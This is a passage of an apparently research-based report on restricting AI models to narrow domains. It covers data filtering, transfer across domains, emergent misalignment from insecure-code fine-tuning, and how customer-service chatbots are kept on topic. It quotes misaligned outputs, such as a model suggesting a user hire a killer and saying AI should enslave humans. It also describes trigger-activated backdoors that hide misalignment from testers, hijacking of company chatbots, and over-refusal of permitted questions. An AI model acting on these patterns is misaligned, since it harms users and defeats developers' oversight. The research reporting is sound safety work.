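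A developer can also train the model to refuse questions about the removed subject. Rathi and Radford found that a model doesn't need knowledge of a subject to recognise questions about it. After the same training in refusing medical questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as many of them as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think this model had learned to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But in a related test, small token-filtered models had trouble with a finer distinction, between neurology and infectious disease, so a developer who wanted to permit one and forbid the other would need another method.

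A company that runs the model on its own servers can make use of this weakness by controlling which text the model receives. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database on the sensitive subject and withholding it from everyone else. The company then has to maintain this restriction on inputs whenever it adds a new source of text. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because users decide what to connect to it.

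### Whether a model can work out what is missing

A model might also infer the missing knowledge without any new text. Yudkowsky objected to epistemic exclusion on the grounds that facts are linked, so the remaining data may contain enough hints to reconstruct the removed facts.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on the distances and directions between well-known cities and a place called "City 50337". None of the documents identified the place as Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away from it, but distances to a few points are enough to locate a place on a map. They did the same for four other cities, with about 5,000 examples each.

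When asked to name the cities, the model was right 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When choosing between typical foods from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. It did this without writing out any reasoning, and the distances weren't in the prompt, so it must have combined the evidence during training. A person monitoring the model would have found no document that stated the fact and no written reasoning that led to it.

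The model was less successful at other puzzles. It could usually state a simple rule such as "add 14" after training on pairs of numbers, but it struggled with rules that combined several operations. When the examples came from an unnamed mixture of two rules, it identified the pair more often than chance, but still did badly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four puzzles tested with both models. Even so, the researchers thought the models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

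In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models, mainly a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, on the birth years of invented people and on facts such as which people shared a birth year. They then asked the models questions that required combining two of these facts, and got almost entirely negative results.

| Question | Guessing | Facts learned in training | Facts in the prompt |
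|---|---|---|---|
| Were two people born in the same year, given each one's birth year? | 50% | 50.8% | 100% |
| When was a person born, given someone else born in the same year? | 5% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Were two people born in the same year, given a third born in the same year as each? | 50% | 50.5% | 89.3% |

The model could easily combine facts given in its prompt, but not facts it had learned in training. Hu and colleagues attribute this more to poor recall than to poor reasoning. Placing the two facts needed for an answer side by side in the training text barely helped. Teaching the model to write down the relevant facts before answering helped when it had to recall birth years, but not when it had to recall how two people were related.

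The two experiments differ in how much evidence the model had. Thousands of examples all pointed to one location for City 50337, while each birth-year question depended on one particular pair of facts. The hints that remain after filtering could resemble either case. A model can probably reconstruct a subject more easily when hints about it appear throughout the training data than when it depends on a few specific facts.

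GPT-3.5 also had a big advantage in the geography puzzle, because its original training data covered Paris and it only had to connect a new name to the city. If everything about Paris had been removed from that data, the model might still have inferred City 50337's location from the distances, but it couldn't have inferred from them what people eat there. Data filtering is meant to create this larger gap in what a model learns.

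Rathi and Radford's filtered models provide more direct evidence. Their training data still included biology and chemistry, yet they scored near chance on the two medical exams, so the models hadn't reconstructed medicine from neighbouring subjects. Much of medicine comes from trials on patients, and a safe dose would be hard to deduce from general chemistry. Arithmetic would be far harder to remove, as in Yudkowsky's example of 333.

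These models were all small or old, however. Today's strongest models are much better at long written reasoning, where they can use facts recalled at one step in the next. Failures in 2024 are therefore weak evidence that a current model couldn't fill a gap in its knowledge, particularly if the missing knowledge can be worked out by reasoning and doesn't have to be measured.

### A hacking skill that mostly remained

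In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing a dangerous subject from a model close to the frontier. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. The announcement came amid fears that more autonomous AI would greatly increase hacking, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The removal had a modest effect, based on the figures in Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). It lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, while the previous version, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. The removal therefore cancelled 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.5-point increase, or about a sixth.

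Part of the explanation may be that the filtering came late. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model uses the same base as Kimi K3, with substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. If Moonshot filtered only this later training, the base would have kept whatever it had learned about hacking. Moonshot's result is therefore not a fair test of what filtering from the start could do in such a large model.

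Hacking may also be harder to remove than hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works mainly for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and less well for broad tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. Their reason is that a model can be rude without knowing anything in particular. Other researchers have found that filtering out toxic text doesn't reliably make a model safer, and sometimes makes it easier to manipulate.

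Hacking falls partly into both groups. It takes specific facts about computer systems, but it also takes ordinary programming skill, since finding a flaw to exploit is a lot like finding one to fix. Moonshot promotes the new model as a rival to the best American ones at coding, and training it to write and repair software probably made it better at breaking software too. Removing hacking as thoroughly as Rathi and Radford removed medicine might also remove much of the programming ability that Moonshot's customers want.

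## Training on one task and what changes elsewhere

Researchers call it *transfer* when training in one domain changes a model's performance or behaviour in another. For example, practice at repairing software may have improved Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking. Transfer can affect skills, such as mathematics and programming, and conduct, such as whether a model gives harmful advice. A safety argument that relies on a system being narrow therefore has to account for what fine-tuning changes outside the system's intended domain.

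### Learning mathematics from Snake

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers used reinforcement learning, with a large reward for a correct answer and a small one for the right format.

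The model's average score on three tests of mathematics with pictures rose from 47.7% to 50.6%, though the added training included no mathematics problems. A model that other researchers had trained on mathematics from the same starting point scored 50.1%. The score on arithmetic and spatial questions about scenes of coloured blocks rose much more, from 54.9% to 81.7%. Training on Snake helped more with coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with angles and lengths. When the researchers trained a copy on Snake with random moves marked as correct, its mathematics score barely changed, at 47.5%, so practice at answering questions was not enough to produce the gain.

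However, the games came with written hints about how to think, such as calculating the distance to each apple. Training on Snake alone produced a mathematics score of 49.4% with these hints and 48.0% without them, so most of that small gain depended on advice that was already fairly mathematical. The improvement on the block scenes remained without the hints.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect, using a library of more than 100 kinds of problem that a program can generate and mark. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, even though the model remained poor at the games. Training on step-by-step procedures raised its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. However, training on either algebra or games lowered the score on a set of visual pattern puzzles by about two points.

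In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same amount of reinforcement learning on either 100 games, 100 mathematics problems or 100 programming problems, then tested them on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym.

| Training | Score on Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|
| None | 56.0% |
| Programming | 59.0% |
| Mathematics | 62.3% |
| Games | 63.5% |

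Games did best, but only by about one point over mathematics. On separate tests of competition mathematics and software repair, the results were inconclusive.

### When transfer fails or does harm

Other game experiments found transfer only to fairly similar tasks. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a small version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The model's score on one version of a block-stacking task rose from 9.0% to 29.5%, and its score at finding products in a simulated online shop rose from 7.0% to 19.1%. Its school mathematics score barely changed, but it started at 89.5% and had little room to improve. Its score at writing database queries fell from 25.0% to 17.5%.

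Mathematics training can also hurt programming. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a general 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary mathematics problems. Its average score on logic puzzles rose from 9.1% to 24.1%, but its average on two programming tests fell from 67.5% to 60.6%. They trained another copy only on CountDown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its programming average fell to 29.6%.

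These averages don't necessarily mean the model lost its ability to program. After the ordinary mathematics training, its score on one programming test rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its score on the other fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. The researchers also found that training on code could make a model format its answers to other questions in a way the marking program couldn't read. A lower score can therefore reflect a change in formatting rather than a lost skill, and a change in formatting is probably much easier for an owner to reverse.

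### Drawing out what a model already knows

All these models had gone through *pretraining*, a language model's broad initial training, before they were trained on a game. The pretraining data included plenty of algebra, so it is hard to tell whether the game training taught them mathematics or made them better at using mathematics they had already learned.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence for the second explanation in *When Domains Interact*. They trained each copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

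| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They contained no algebra or geometry, yet practising them improved the model's mathematics almost as much as practising mathematics did. Yang and colleagues suspect that pretraining had included so much mathematics that almost any practice at reasoning could bring out the mathematical ability the model already had. Pretraining had probably included far fewer problems like those in the logic and puzzle tests, so the model had to learn to solve them through direct practice.

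The starting model made a similar difference in Stojanovski and colleagues' work. They trained two general models of about the same size on generated mathematics problems, then tested them on an established set of competition-style questions. Alibaba's Qwen improved by 9.7 points and Meta's Llama by 1.1.

The order of training also mattered. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they trained it on mathematics first, its science score reached 40.8%. An owner who adds uses one at a time may therefore get a different system depending on the order.

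If training on games mostly draws out skills a model already has, we can learn little from these experiments about systems that were narrow from the start. Othello-GPT, for example, has no algebra skills that training on another board game could draw out. The results are relevant to products that look narrow but run on a general model.

### Why rewards transfer further than examples

*Imitation* here means fine-tuning a model to reproduce worked answers, usually from a stronger model. When Xie and colleagues used imitation instead of rewards on the same Snake data, the mathematics score fell from 47.7% to 38.0%.

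Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same set of mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
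|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning and imitation both taught mathematics well, but imitation damaged the other two abilities. This is partly because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produced, so it can improve the model without changing its habits much. A teacher's solutions may contain many phrases and habits that the model would rarely have used. Imitation makes all of them more likely, including those that have no bearing on whether the answer is right.

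The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far training has moved a model's predictions. If *q*(*x*) is the original probability of each possible next token *x*, and *p*(*x*) is its probability after training, then

*D* = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂( *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) )

The divergence *D* between the trained model's token probabilities and the original model's is zero if nothing has changed. If a model originally gave two tokens a 50% chance each and now gives them 80% and 20%, *D* is 0.8 log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. Huan and colleagues found much smaller values after training with rewards than after training by imitation. Training with rewards mainly changed the use of words that direct an argument, such as "But" and "So", while imitation also changed many words irrelevant to the task.

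Training with rewards doesn't always preserve other skills, though. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train a Qwen model and Google's Gemma on the same mathematics problems. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse.

Their explanation treats reasoning as two steps, in which the model chooses a method and then carries it out. Let *S* be the methods that received the most support from similar training problems, and *M* the methods that work on a new problem. In an idealised version of reward training, the chance of choosing a working method afterwards is

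*P*_after(*M*) = *P*_before(*S* and *M*) / *P*_before(*S*)

where "*S* and *M*" means the methods in both groups. Suppose a model would try exhaustive search on 50% of its attempts at a new problem, algebra on 30% and a diagram on 20%. Its training rewarded algebra and diagrams. If only algebra works on the new problem, its chance of choosing the right method rises from 30% to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If only exhaustive search works, the chance falls from 50% to zero. The same training can therefore help with one task and ruin another.

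Imitation is riskier in this account because it supports only the methods the teacher demonstrated. If the teacher always drew diagrams, the student would stop using algebra, even though algebra would also have given the right answers in training. Reward training would keep both methods. A real model would rarely lose a method completely, but the example shows how one process can produce results that seem to conflict.

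Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the Qwen model used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions, before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as we would expect if training mainly changes how often a model uses its existing methods. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that the original model had not used in its 16 attempts at the same question. Some of these methods may have been new, while others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

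### Insecure code and harmful advice

Fine-tuning can change more than skills. *Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, and *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones.

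Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and receives code with a security flaw. The answers contained only code, with no explanation. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to programming. It suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a killer, and it wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

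The controls help explain the result. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so the cause wasn't programming practice in general. Training on the same insecure code didn't have it either when the user had asked for that code, for example to teach a security class. The assistant was quietly harming the user only when the user hadn't asked for insecure code, so Betley and colleagues think the intent that the examples imply matters more than their content.

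They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Those models did what users asked but volunteered harmful ideas less than the insecure-code model did. The insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones. A company that tested only whether its model still refused dangerous requests could miss those answers.

Even training on lists of numbers can make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be evil, asked it to continue sequences of numbers, and trained a fresh model on the results without the instruction. The lists included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fresh model gave misaligned answers, particularly when the questions had the same format as the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes a related experiment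 whose lists came from a model made misaligned by training on insecure code. The researchers removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, but training on the rest could still cause misalignment. Checking new data for objectionable content may therefore not be enough if another model produced it.

### Why the broad change may be easier to learn

A model trained to give bad medical advice could, for example, become harmful in general or learn to be harmful only on medical questions. The narrower rule seems closer to what the examples teach, and experts in a survey registered before the results were known failed to predict that models would become harmful in general.

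Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, argue that the general rule is easier for the network to learn because it is more efficient and more stable. A rule is efficient if a small change to the network is enough to fit the training examples well, and stable if the learned behaviour survives small disturbances. Unlike the general rule, the narrow rule also requires the network to recognise medical questions.

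Soligo and colleagues could still train the narrow version. Their earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes how they penalised changes in the model's answers outside medicine, measured by the divergence *D* defined above. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. A network can therefore confine a change to one domain, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reward this. The penalty depends on developers choosing suitable examples from outside the domain, and they might overlook a use that someone adds later.

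A commenter on the update suggested why the general rule might even fit the medical examples better than the narrow one. If a model following the narrow rule fails to recognise a question as medical, it gives good advice where the training data contain bad advice, and training penalises the mistake heavily. A model that is always harmful never makes that mistake. This is plausible, though the same reasoning would apply to a harmless trait, such as always answering in rhyme.

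In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the better a model fitted its narrow training data, the more misaligned it usually became elsewhere. They also tried 29 schedules for varying the size of the training steps while training one model on risky financial advice. None gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere for the same success on the training task. Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping the training early would solve the problem.

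### Is it surprising, and is it one thing?

In August 2026 Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, objected that the effect is ordinary generalisation and that researchers can predict much of it. They recorded a model's activations for 822 varied questions before any harmful training. Let **a** be the activations for one question, written as a list of numbers, and **c** the average list for the questions in the harmful training data. The distance between them is

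*d* = 1 − (**a** · **c**) / (|**a**| |**c**|)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. After the training, the models generally gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 means a perfect inverse ranking.

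Format also had a large effect. When the researchers rewrote medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average. This result weakens the popular idea that bad training switches a model to an evil character. If it did, the harm should appear more evenly, as it did when the researchers instructed a model to be evil.

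They also disputed a claim by Soligo and colleagues that different bad datasets push a model's activations in much the same direction. This was true for advice datasets, but the directions for advice and code were often almost unrelated. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction associated with insecure code made the misalignment worse. A developer therefore can't rely on one internal adjustment to correct every case.

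Because the spread can be predicted, owners could estimate before fine-tuning which kinds of question are most at risk and test those first. The spread can still be harmful, and because the correlation is only an average, there may be exceptions far from the training data.

The other main objection concerns measurement. Many studies rely on fewer than ten questions, use another language model to judge the answers, and report a single rate of misaligned answers. That rate can change with the judge or the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. It may also include answers that are merely confused because fine-tuning damaged the model.

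*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. The researchers applied it to eight models and 13 harmful fine-tuning datasets, leaving out any items from the domain of the fine-tuning. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same questions with good answers. The controls showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the harmful answers caused the increase in the other models. But models with nearly the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds they showed. A company would need different safeguards for a model that deceives more than for one that discriminates more.

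Even in a careful experiment, researchers can mistake a superficial feature for a deep change. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers first found that a few good examples could almost instantly undo emergent misalignment. Much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers made the lengths similar, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. The misalignment did spread beyond the training task in these experiments, but it was much more fragile than a permanent change of character would be.

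### Good behaviour that stayed narrow

Good behaviour, like bad behaviour, can sometimes spread from the few situations in which a model learns it to others. Some *alignment training*, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, relies on this. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report experiments on older versions of Claude, the company's language model. They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its misbehaviour fell almost to zero on a test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow.

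Training the model more directly, on cases that resembled the test, was less successful. Its test score improved, but the results of separate behaviour audits did not. A developer who looked only at the test would have concluded that the model had become safer in general.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

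These results are consistent with the work on emergent misalignment. Soligo and colleagues' explanation depends only on which rule fits the training examples most easily, so it applies to good behaviour as well as bad. A general model already behaves well in most conversations, so if it fails one type of test, the easiest correction may be a special rule for situations that look like that test. Training a model to advise other people on many kinds of dilemma offers no such shortcut, and giving good advice may require reasons that also apply to the model's own conduct. This would explain both results, but nobody has established that it is why they differed.

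### When to expect spread

Fine-tuning is most likely to improve a skill in another domain if the model already has much of that skill from pretraining and the new training rewards a method that works in both domains. A legal assistant built on a general model could get better at mathematics after practice at checking contracts for contradictions, but a protein-folding network couldn't, because it has never learned that kind of mathematics. Large gains are less likely in unfamiliar tasks that need their own methods, like the logic problems in Yang and colleagues' tests. Training a model to imitate example answers or follow a rigid answer format makes it more likely to lose skill in other domains.

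Changes in behaviour are most likely to spread when the examples suggest a general trait and give no reason to confine it to one situation. A model that learns to hide faults in a company's products from customers might also hide other things, since nothing in the examples limits the dishonesty to products. If the model instead learns to play a dishonest salesperson at a trainee's request, the dishonesty has an innocent explanation and, by analogy with the security class, should be much less likely to spread.

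The spread also depends on how closely an input resembles the training data, so testers can miss it. Betley and colleagues made models that were misaligned only when a particular word or other trigger appeared in the user's message. Testers who left out the trigger would find nothing wrong. The same could happen by accident if a company fine-tunes a model on structured forms, tests it in ordinary conversation, and later connects it to another department that also uses forms.

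Training data chosen with good intentions can still cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on real answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Domingues and colleagues' controls, by contrast, showed almost no misalignment, so harmless data usually seems to be safe, but this isn't guaranteed.

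Fine-tuning a general model on one domain doesn't restrict it to that domain, and may change how it behaves in others. An owner who wants to keep the changes within one domain has to train for that explicitly, as Soligo and colleagues did, and repeat the tests outside the domain whenever new training data arrive.

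## Customer-service chatbots kept to their subject

In December 2025, users got a chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. The Information reported that Sierra, the start-up whose software ran the chatbot, apologised to Gap and blamed a "bad actor". According to EMARKETER's *Gap's AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns*, Sierra said that someone had tried to trick the chatbots of more than a dozen of its clients. Sierra said its abuse detection had caught every attempt except the one on Gap, where the safeguards had been "inadvertently misconfigured".

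Other chatbots answered off-topic questions without being tricked. A reporter for The Information asked the chatbot of Glean, which sells AI search software, how much vodka to buy for a party of about 20 people, and it recommended two or three bottles. It also answered when he asked for medical and legal advice in case a guest got hurt.

Most older company chatbots could only return one of a small set of prepared replies. This restriction was very stable, but it made the chatbots much less useful. Newer ones run on general language models that contain plenty of information about vodka and history, so the company has to stop the model from using most of what it learned.

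Off-topic answers are usually just embarrassing, but the company pays for the computing power each one uses. In March 2026, developers discovered that the ordering chatbot at the restaurant chain Chipotle would write computer code. One of them then connected the chatbot to a programming tool, which worked until Chipotle changed the product, according to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reports a similar problem with Amazon's shopping assistant.

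### Telling the model to stay on topic

The easiest way to restrict a chatbot is with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that the company places before every conversation. For *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, such as one that books medical appointments. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't do, and included sample refusals and rules for resisting tricks. The researchers then tested 20 open-weight models in these roles.

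The off-topic questions came from a general knowledge exam. The researchers asked each one first in its original form and then in a disguised form, which another language model had reworded to look on-topic without changing the underlying question. For the appointments assistant, an algebra problem might become a question about fitting patients into a timetable. The table shows the English results for four of the larger models.

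| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral did best on disguised questions, but it refused more than a quarter of the questions it was supposed to answer. Extra prompting that pointed the models back to their instructions improved results, by 41% for Llama-3.3. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

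Lei and colleagues treat even a harmless off-topic answer as a sign that the company has lost control of its assistant. That seems too strong for the timetable example, since a helpful receptionist might well do the sum. But someone could disguise a harmful request in the same way, and a model that judges requests by how they look would probably answer it.

### Training the model to refuse

A company that can retrain its model has more ways to keep it on its subject. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compares several of them, mainly on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

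- **System prompt.** The model receives an instruction to answer only certain kinds of request. All the other methods use this prompt too.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model learns to imitate good answers to permitted requests, and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else.
- **Preference training.** The model sees a good answer and a refusal for each request, and learns which of the two to prefer.
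- **Probe.** A small classifier reads the unchanged model's activations and decides whether to refuse.
- **Circuit breakers.** Training scrambles the model's activations on off-topic requests, as O'Brien and colleagues did for hazardous biology.

Circuit breakers compare a model's activations before training, **h**, with its activations after training, **h′**. On permitted requests, training penalises any difference between them, |**h** − **h′**|². On off-topic requests, it penalises max(0, cos(**h**, **h′**)), which falls to zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. The model then can't produce a sensible answer. One such model repeated "TV" over and over when asked to write a letter to its younger self. A product would therefore have to replace this output with a polite refusal.

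Yunis and colleagues mainly asked how varied the off-topic training examples need to be. A company can easily collect examples of some irrelevant requests, but not of every kind its customers might make. The study found that plain fine-tuning works best when the off-topic examples are varied, and that circuit breakers work better than fine-tuning when they are not.

In one experiment, the model was allowed to do several kinds of task. In the first set-up, it could do six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and its off-topic training examples came only from mathematics and running small programs. In the second, mathematics and running small programs were the permitted tasks, and the off-topic examples came from the six language tasks. The table shows how often each method refused permitted requests, which it should rarely do, and how often it refused off-topic requests of a kind absent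 from its training, which it should nearly always do.

| Method | Language tasks permitted: permitted requests refused | Language tasks permitted: unfamiliar off-topic requests refused | Mathematics and programs permitted: permitted requests refused | Mathematics and programs permitted: unfamiliar off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
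| Preference training | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7% | 54% | 26% | 64% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

With every method except the system prompt, the model refused at least 95% of off-topic requests of a familiar kind, so unfamiliar requests are the harder problem. With fine-tuning, it refused more of these in the second set-up, as we would expect from the more varied examples, though the permitted tasks had also changed. Fine-tuning also made the model much better at the permitted tasks. It averaged 0.46 on the language tasks, compared with 0.25 with circuit breakers, which leave the model's ability on permitted requests roughly unchanged.

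Most methods worked fairly well with as few as 128 examples, and quite fine boundaries were possible, such as allowing summaries of news but not of anything else. However, circuit breakers were hard to tune, and training for slightly more or less time could greatly change the result. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning or a probe unless the off-topic examples lack variety.

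They also attacked the restricted models, for example by starting with a permitted task and then switching to a forbidden one. Circuit breakers and the probe generally resisted best, but no method was close to perfect. Fine-tuning and preference training changed the model's activations only towards the end of the prompt, while circuit breakers changed them throughout, which may explain why circuit breakers were harder to get around.

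### A small model that checks a large one

All these results come from trying particular attacks, and someone may invent a better one. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted a limit that holds for every possible prompt, which they call *domain certification*. Their method adds a small *guide model*, trained from scratch only on text from the permitted domain. In their medical example, the general model has 8 billion parameters and the guide has 184 million. They trained the guide on about 200,000 medical question-and-answer pairs and some of the general model's own answers to such questions.

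The combined system works as follows.

1. The general model *L* reads the prompt *x* and proposes an answer *y*, which is *N* tokens long.
2. The system looks up *L*(*y*|*x*), the probability that *L* gives this answer to this prompt. It also calculates *G*(*y*), the probability that the guide produces the same answer without seeing any prompt.
3. If log₂( *L*(*y*|*x*) / *G*(*y*) ) ≤ *kN*, the user receives the answer. The company chooses *k*, which sets how far *L*'s probability may exceed the guide's for each token.
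4. Otherwise *L* tries again. After *T* failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

As an invented example, suppose *k* is 5 and *L* proposes a 20-token answer, giving each token a probability of 1/2. If the answer is about medicine, the guide might give each token a probability of 1/8. *L*'s probability is then 4 times the guide's, a difference of 2 bits per token. This is less than *k*, so the answer passes. If the answer explains how to commit tax fraud, the guide might give each token a probability of only 1/1,024. The difference is then 9 bits per token, which is more than *k*, so the system rejects the answer.

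Let *M*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the whole system gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt,

*M*(*y*|*x*) ≤ 2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*)

The proof has two cases. If *L*(*y*|*x*) is greater than 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*), the answer fails the test in step 3, so the user never receives it. Otherwise, each attempt produces the answer with a probability of at most 2^(*kN*) *G*(*y*), and *T* attempts raise that probability by a factor of at most *T*. The right-hand side doesn't contain *x*, so changing the prompt can't change the bound.

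With one attempt, the limit for the tax-fraud answer is 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. For the medical answer, the formula gives 2⁴⁰, which is more than 1 and so sets no limit, as the company would want.

An attacker usually writes a jailbreak to make the model very likely to give a forbidden answer, but here a high probability causes the system to reject that answer. The attacker instead has to find a prompt that makes the answer unlikely enough to pass, and then hope that *L* still produces it.

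The guide would make a poor chatbot by itself because its answers are much worse than the general model's, but it only has to separate medical text from other text. The system uses the small model's restricted knowledge to restrict the large model's outputs.

### One failure a year

Emde and colleagues give the example of a company that handles 10 requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. The company receives about 315 million requests a year, so the probability of failure on each request must be at most about 3 × 10⁻⁹. They round this to 10⁻⁹.

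But this limit applies to each forbidden answer separately. There are countless ways to word advice on tax fraud, and the system might give any of them. If the company wanted at most one failure a year across a list of 1,000 forbidden answers, it would need a limit of about 1 in 315 billion for each. Emde and colleagues explain that they use the worst case because there are far too many forbidden answers to add up the limits for all of them.

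Even the worst case is only an estimate, because the company tests a sample of forbidden answers. Anyone can calculate the limit for a given answer exactly, but to certify a whole domain the company would have to do this for every forbidden answer. For the medical system, the sample came from a set of general questions and answers on subjects such as geography. A forbidden answer outside the sample could have a higher limit than any in it, particularly if it resembles medical text.

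A stricter limit also makes the system refuse more legitimate answers. In the medical example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for every answer in the sample meant refusing 15% of good medical answers. If an attacker who had found the best possible prompt sent 10 requests a second, that limit would still allow a particular forbidden answer about once every three hours.

On a standard set of medical research questions, the general model scored 73.4% without the check. When the researchers counted only correct answers that also passed the check, the score fell to 66.7% with a limit of 1 in 100,000 and to 47.7% with a limit of 1 in 10 billion. The company that can tolerate one failure a year would get a score between those two. That drop may be acceptable for a system that could do serious harm, but a shop would probably rather risk an occasional off-topic answer.

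### On-topic answers that are still wrong

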